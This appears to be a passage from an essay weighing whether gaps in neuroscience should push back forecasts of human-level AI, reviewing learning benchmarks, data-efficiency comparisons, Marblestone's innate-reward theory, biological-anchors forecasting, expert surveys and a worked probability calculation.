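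*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures learning across a series of related tasks. In one test, a system answers 40 questions about a database with confusing names and inconsistent formats. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question and scores better the fewer it uses. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

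To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with its accumulated experience and from a fresh start every time:

gain = (score with experience − score from fresh start) ÷ (maximum score − score from fresh start)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves through experience. If a system saves 20% of its queries from a fresh start and 60% with experience, out of a maximum of 100%, its gain is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best gain across six fields, 25.4%, with the simplest method, keeping the whole history in the context window. The same model with a notepad reached 18.2%, and the most expensive dedicated memory system only 8.6%. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback.

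The gain is a share of the possible improvement, not a comparison with people, who might also fall well short of 100%. The models were several months old by December 2026.

More recent results come from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which a system plays an obscure board game ten times and is scored on the better of its last two games. The software repeatedly compacts the system's context, so the system can reliably keep specific details only by writing notes. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing the ten-game score with the same model's score when it gets only two games.

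In July 2026 the models' learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 had achieved 5 more of the game's 21 objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3. GPT-6 Astra's average score is above the median human player's, although Epoch AI had results from only 13 people.

Outside auditors had recommended that Epoch AI force the models to reorganise their notes. Epoch AI did not do this, and found that more capable models took better notes anyway. This is good evidence that part of the gap can close without new knowledge of the brain. But when Epoch AI gave models 18 games instead of ten, the extra practice had little effect. People who work at something difficult often keep improving for much longer.

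### How much data people and machines need

Children typically hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is very roughly 11 trillion words, or over 100,000 times as many as a child typically hears by that age.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because children also see, touch and act. Yann LeCun has made a rough estimate of what a four-year-old has seen, assuming 16,000 waking hours and one byte per second through each of 2 million optic nerve fibres:

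2,000,000 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

At about four bytes per token, Llama 3's training text comes to 6 × 10^13 bytes, about half as much data as a young child takes in through sight. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't fully explain why children need so much less language than models do. Some of a model's training data also goes into learning far more facts than any child learns.

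Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has tested how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, including a lot of transcribed speech. The organisers reported that the first year's winning models outscored models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar, such as preferring "the cats annoy Tim" to "the cats annoys Tim", and fairly simple language understanding.

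So a machine doesn't need trillions of words to learn much of English grammar. However, entrants could train on the same words many times, while a child hears most sentences once. None of the models could reason or converse like a 13-year-old. Improving the network's design helped more than trying to imitate childhood. Many teams gave their models simple material before harder material, mostly without success. In 2024 no entry that combined pictures with text beat the organisers' own basic models.

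AI systems' need for a lot of data is an obstacle mainly for subjects that are rare or private, such as how a particular company handles complaints. Even there, a trained model can often learn from very few examples in its context window. If a user defines an invented word once, the model can usually use it correctly for the rest of the conversation. But this learning is temporary, and making it permanent is hard.

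### Marblestone's argument about innate rewards

In Patel's interview *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at DeepMind, offers a theory of why people learn so much from so little. An artificial network depends on its design, learning rule, starting weights and training goal, and Marblestone suspects that AI researchers have neglected the goal. A language model begins with one simple goal, predicting the next token. Evolution may have given the brain many goals, which apply to different regions at different ages and together act as a curriculum.

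This raises the question of how genes could set a goal that involves things evolution never encountered, such as being embarrassed on a podcast. Marblestone's answer comes from Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and supplies innate reactions and rewards. For fear of spiders, it works roughly like this:

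1. The Steering Subsystem has its own crude vision. When something small and dark scuttles towards the body, it triggers a flinch and a negative reward.
2. Part of the amygdala learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens.
3. To make that prediction, it uses what the cortex has learned about the world, including the idea of a spider.
4. Later, hearing "there's a spider on your back" is enough to set off the prediction, and the person is afraid.

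The genes only have to specify a simple detector and a part that learns to predict the detector's output. Learning then extends the reaction to words and ideas. A few thousand such rules would fit easily into the genome, which could explain how a small genome produces such capable learners.

Marblestone's main evidence is that surveys of cells, especially in mice, have found many more unusual cell types in the steering regions than in the cortex. We would expect this if the steering regions contain many separate innate circuits and the cortex repeats one general design. But nobody knows what most of these cells do, so the evidence is consistent with the theory but is not a direct test of it.

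Marblestone wants to map brains to find these signals. E11 Bio, a project that Convergent Research supports, aims to cut the cost of mapping a mouse brain from billions of dollars to tens of millions. At that price per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost tens of billions. Marblestone would start by mapping a whole mouse brain, the human Steering Subsystem, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts.

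Patel objected that researchers can read every weight in a language model and still can't explain why it is intelligent. Marblestone replied that researchers do know its design, learning rule and training goal, and that neuroscientists should look for the same things in the brain without trying to decode every circuit. This approach makes the task much smaller, though researchers would still have to identify from a wiring map which signals act as rewards.

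The theory is plausible, but it gives only limited support to the objection from neuroscience. Marblestone accepts that language models learned language without the social instincts that children rely on, and he makes no strong claim that such models can't reach human-level intelligence. He also says that, in Byrnes's view, an AI needs far fewer innate drives to be capable than to have human-like ethics, so the main reason to study the Steering Subsystem is to make AI safe. Engineers can also design their own rewards, as they already do for mathematics and code. The brain's rewards would matter most for tasks where nobody knows how to design a good reward.

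### What neurobiologists and engineers say

In Fellous and colleagues' report, the neurobiologist Michael Stryker thinks a real artificial intelligence needs a model of the world that includes objects, time, space, causes and other people's minds. He says language models have no such model, and that neurobiologists are "still clueless about how the human brain does this".

If nobody knows how the brain builds its model of the world, it is hard to be confident that training on text can't produce one. According to the report's introduction, language models do seem to have an internal model of the world, though not everyone agrees.

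Other participants focus on learning. Anthony Zador points out that children learn concepts from a handful of examples, while language models need something like the entire internet. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist, says today's language models will not lead to human-like AI because they make things up and cannot learn continually from experience. But he expects language models with software tools to do a lot of the work people do, and thinks the term "AGI" confuses this ability with human-like thinking.

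Some participants disagreed that AI should follow the brain closely. Tobi Delbruck, who designs brain-inspired sensors and chips, wrote that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back". Shihab Shamma, an engineer who studies hearing, had the impression that very few of the scientists there believed in any limit to what AI could become. The participants were not a representative sample, and many work on bringing neuroscience and AI together, so their enthusiasm for brain-inspired methods is unsurprising.

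### What would count as evidence

The best test would be to give an AI system and a capable person the same unfamiliar job for six months, with the same information and feedback. In the last month, a fresh copy of the AI system, without the earlier experience, would do the same tasks. The difference between the two copies' performance would show how much the system had learned, and comparing the experienced copy with the person would show whether it had learned enough to match them.

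If the AI system kept up with the person without its builders using any new discoveries about the brain, the objection would lose its best remaining example. If AI systems kept levelling off after a few weeks, even with larger contexts, better notes and more training, the objection would look stronger but still be unproven, because the cause might be the cost of computing or a lack of suitable training tasks. The strongest evidence for the objection would be a long period of failure that ended only when engineers copied a newly discovered brain mechanism.

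Success with something like Google's sleep method would be harder to interpret. It would show that engineers can get useful ideas from neuroscience, but the main idea, using a fast-learning memory store to train a slow-learning one, has been available since 1995.

Researchers could test Marblestone's theory on a smaller scale by training two similar networks on the same 100 million words, pictures and interactions, and giving one of them rewards based on the Steering Subsystem. If that network learned much more, engineers would have a good reason to study the brain's rewards. But if other teams got the same improvement with rewards they invented themselves, the brain would be one of several sources of good rewards.

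## How far ignorance about the brain should move forecasts of human-level AI

Some forecasters estimate how much computing the brain does, then work out when AI companies will be able to afford that much. Others ignore the brain and extend trends in what AI systems can do. Neither method normally depends on neuroscientists explaining memory, so anyone who thinks ignorance about the brain is an obstacle to human-level AI has to decide how much to adjust the forecast.

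### The brain as a measure

Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* made an early forecast of human-level AI based on the brain's computing speed, which he estimated from the retina. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Moravec put that speed at 10^13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it, and AI to reach human level, around 2010. Supercomputers were that fast by then, but nobody knew how to write a human-level AI program.

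In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a much more careful version known as "biological anchors". Cotra forecast "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did and would probably have to be about as smart as people. The model works roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much computing a brain does. Cotra used Carlsmith's work for this.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train a comparable neural network with the methods of 2020.
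3. Reduce that amount each year as algorithms improve.
4. Estimate how much computing the largest AI project could afford each year, given chip prices and spending.
5. Find the year in which the project can afford the amount required.

Step 2 is the hardest, and Cotra averaged several guesses. The lowest was based on a human lifetime: a brain that does 10^15 operations per second for about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, does 10^24 in total. The data centre that xAI opened in 2024 could in theory do that many in three hours, but it hasn't produced human-level AI, so today's training is evidently much less efficient than human learning. Cotra had allowed for such inefficiency by raising the figure to about 10^28. The highest guess was based on all the computing done by animals' brains during evolution, more than 10^40 operations.

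The guesses in between used this formula:

training operations = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

If a network runs at 10^16 operations per second and needs 10^13 examples, round numbers close to Cotra's, training it takes 10^29 operations when each example lasts one second. If the network has to run for an hour before it gets feedback on each example, training takes 3.6 × 10^32 operations, and if it has to run for a year, about 3 × 10^36.

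According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model's forecast was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

That now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to step 3. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on one paper about image recognition, and openly said that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. The real figure was about 200%. Together with growth in computing, this meant that AI projects' effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year, when Cotra had expected 3.6-fold. The difference matters a great deal over the 12 powers of ten that the model had to cover:

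12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Cotra forecast a later date than the first of these calculations implies, partly because the model assumed that spending growth would slow. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to the model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had already moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, partly because AI had kept improving with more computing, and partly because she now thought AI would transform the world soon after it could automate AI research, a lower bar than automating science in general. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that forecasts she had made that January already looked too conservative, and gave a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research and development by the end of the year. None of these revisions came from a discovery about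 the brain.

The model can also be used to estimate how much uncertainty about the brain's computing power should move the forecast. The top of Carlsmith's main range for that power is 10,000 times the bottom. If effective computing grows 10.7-fold a year, moving from the bottom to the top delays human-level AI by about four years, or about eight if larger networks need proportionally more examples. With Cotra's slower growth rate, the delay is 7 to 14 years. These delays would matter a lot to an investor, but they are far too short to suggest that human-level AI is centuries away.

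### Yudkowsky's criticism and the reply

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is a mistake. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing they would need at each level of knowledge. Only the amount of available computing can be read off a graph, and Moravec's forecast of human-level AI failed even though he got that amount right.

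Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from the brain's computing power to forecasting it from the brain's electricity use. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He expects them to use computing in very different ways too.

Defenders of biological anchors reply that the model was meant mainly to set a rough upper limit. If a brute-force method would work and somebody can afford it by 2052, somebody will probably have used it or found something cheaper by then. This reply is reasonable if the brute-force method works, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would level off at not much better than GPT-4. AI systems have since gone far beyond that level. Developers have added a lot to GPT-3's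 design, especially reinforcement learning, so this isn't a clean test, but it does favour Cotra's assumption that more computing would keep improving AI.

Yudkowsky has done better on the date, however. He expected AI well before 2050 because he thought people would keep looking for better methods. Astral Codex Ten concludes that no new paradigm has appeared, but that he was still right to expect an earlier date.

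Yudkowsky's criticism of Moravec also applies to the objection from neuroscience. Moravec knew how much computing was available, but his forecast date depended mostly on his guess about how much AI would need. People who raise the objection know that neuroscientists can't explain memory, but their date depends mostly on a guess about how much of that explanation AI's builders will need.

### Forecasts that leave the brain out

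Many recent forecasts start from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of software tasks that a system can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that this "time horizon" doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. By July 2026 the best systems often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test them.

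The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used these measurements to build a model that predicts when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's next update, moved the dates slightly earlier again.

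These dates are for automating one job, and Wiblin gives good reasons to interpret them cautiously. METR's tasks have clear goals, and computers can check success more easily in software than in other kinds of work. METR compared AI systems with people who were new to the code, and someone who knew it well might be up to ten times faster. A system that succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of a given length also typically fails every time on about a third of them.

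The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey that asked the institute's panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

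People often quote 2050 without the assumption attached to it. The experts' answers, including a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 if it happens this century, translate roughly as follows:

| Year | Chance if it happens this century | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore passes 50% in the late 2050s. But a system could match ordinary workers long before it beat the top tenth of every profession, so the panel would presumably give earlier dates for human-level intelligence as defined here.

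### How past forecasts have turned out

Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, but many shorter-term ones can. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen.

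Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve, though he was more optimistic about its progress than most. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of the same year, but AI reached 53% a year before then.

The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the equations that describe fluid flow,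 though formally validating the result could take several years.

Other reviews are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on several other tests, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

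This record is a good reason to expect somewhat earlier dates than the panel's. It's hard to say how much earlier, because most of the scored forecasts are about tests with clear right answers, where AI improves fastest. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right.

### What an insider and a sceptic base their views on

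R&D World reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman bases his forecast of AGI within a couple of years on watching the models improve. An OpenAI engineer who couldn't get AI to do difficult systems programming later gave a new model a design document, and it wrote the program, measured its speed and improved it. Brockman also says better initial training makes every later stage of development easier. He has a commercial interest in people believing him, but his argument doesn't rely on claims about the brain, so ignorance about it doesn't directly weaken the argument.

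Gary Marcus, too, argues against such dates without relying on claims about synapses. He thinks the mind has many different parts, so he would rather combine different kinds of program than keep enlarging one. He also compares the gains from more data and computing to Moore's law, which he says has run out.

Marcus's record is mixed. He predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint people, and it did. But in July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", according to Todd, and Schmidt turned out to be right.

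The sceptical argument closest to the objection is that AI lacks some crucial ability that current training can't produce. In 2025 many people said this ability was continual learning. Wiblin observes that AI agents became very useful that winter without visible progress on it. He still lists missing abilities among four reasons AGI might take much longer, along with doubts about whether skills learned from checkable tasks will carry over to messier ones. But even if an ability is missing, engineers might develop it without help from neuroscience.

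### A calculation with the objection included

To see how much the objection matters, let p be the probability that nobody can build human-level AI without a discovery that neuroscience has yet to make. Suppose the chance of human-level AI by 2035 is 50% if no such discovery is necessary and 5% if one is. Then

chance by 2035 = (1 − p) × 50% + p × 5%

These inputs are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own. The last column of the table shows the result for someone more optimistic about neuroscience, who replaces the 5% with 20%.

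| p | Chance by 2035 | Chance with faster neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 32% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |

The objection lowers the forecast by nine percentage points if p = 0.2 and by 27 if p = 0.6, so it matters a lot only to someone who thinks the discovery is probably necessary. Evidence that neuroscientists don't understand memory isn't enough to make p high, because p is the probability that engineers need the discovery. Someone could be 99% sure that neuroscientists don't understand memory and still put p at 0.1.

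The value of p should also change as AI improves. Imagine someone who started in 2020 with p = 0.6. They thought there was a 50% chance that AI would be solving famous maths problems by 2026 if no discovery about the brain was necessary, and a 10% chance if one was. By Bayes' rule, after seeing it happen, they should have

p = (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.23

and their chance of human-level AI by 2035 rises from 23% to about 40%. Someone who always thought that AI could do mathematics without neuroscience has no reason to change p because of this result. But they should be able to say which ability would change their mind, and few people who raise the objection do.

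I would not defend an exact value for p, because the sums above are only as accurate as their inputs. Still, 0.2 fits the record of AI better than 0.6, because AI systems have gained many abilities without new discoveries about the brain.

Adding decades to the panel's 2050 forecast because the brain is poorly understood also risks counting that objection twice. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel presumably took their beliefs about neuroscience into account when they answered.

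### Whether AI will speed up neuroscience

Even if human-level AI needs a discovery about the brain, today's AI might help neuroscientists make it sooner. AI programs already trace neurons through electron-microscope images, AlphaFold predicts how proteins at a synapse fit together, and researchers can try out experiments on models trained to predict brain activity.

In the mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct the computer's tracing of a single neuron. At that rate, correcting the tracings of all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours. Better AI could remove most of this work, which is probably the easiest part of brain mapping to automate.

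Other parts of brain research depend on physical equipment and living tissue. At current speeds, 20 of the best electron microscopes would need about four years to image one mouse brain, and a human brain is over 2,000 times as large. Neurons grown in a dish take months to mature. If a project needs four years of analysis and six years of experiments, using AI to make the analysis ten times faster would cut the total from ten years to 6.4, a speedup of only about 1.6 times.

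Data are another limit. An article in The Transmitter's 2026 series *AI in neuroscience* argues that the first foundation models of the brain exist because some areas of neuroscience had already agreed on standards, slow work that AI can't do for the other areas. The Transmitter also reports on a study which found that small brain-imaging studies are unlikely to identify consistent anatomical changes in conditions such as autism and schizophrenia. Analyzing the same samples faster wouldn't fix that.

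There seems to be good evidence that AI speeds up particular steps, but nobody appears to have measured whether neuroscience as a whole is making discoveries faster, so the faster column in the table is a guess. It would be much more plausible if AI could design and run most experiments by itself, but such an AI would already be doing much of the cognitive work that, according to the objection, AI can't do.
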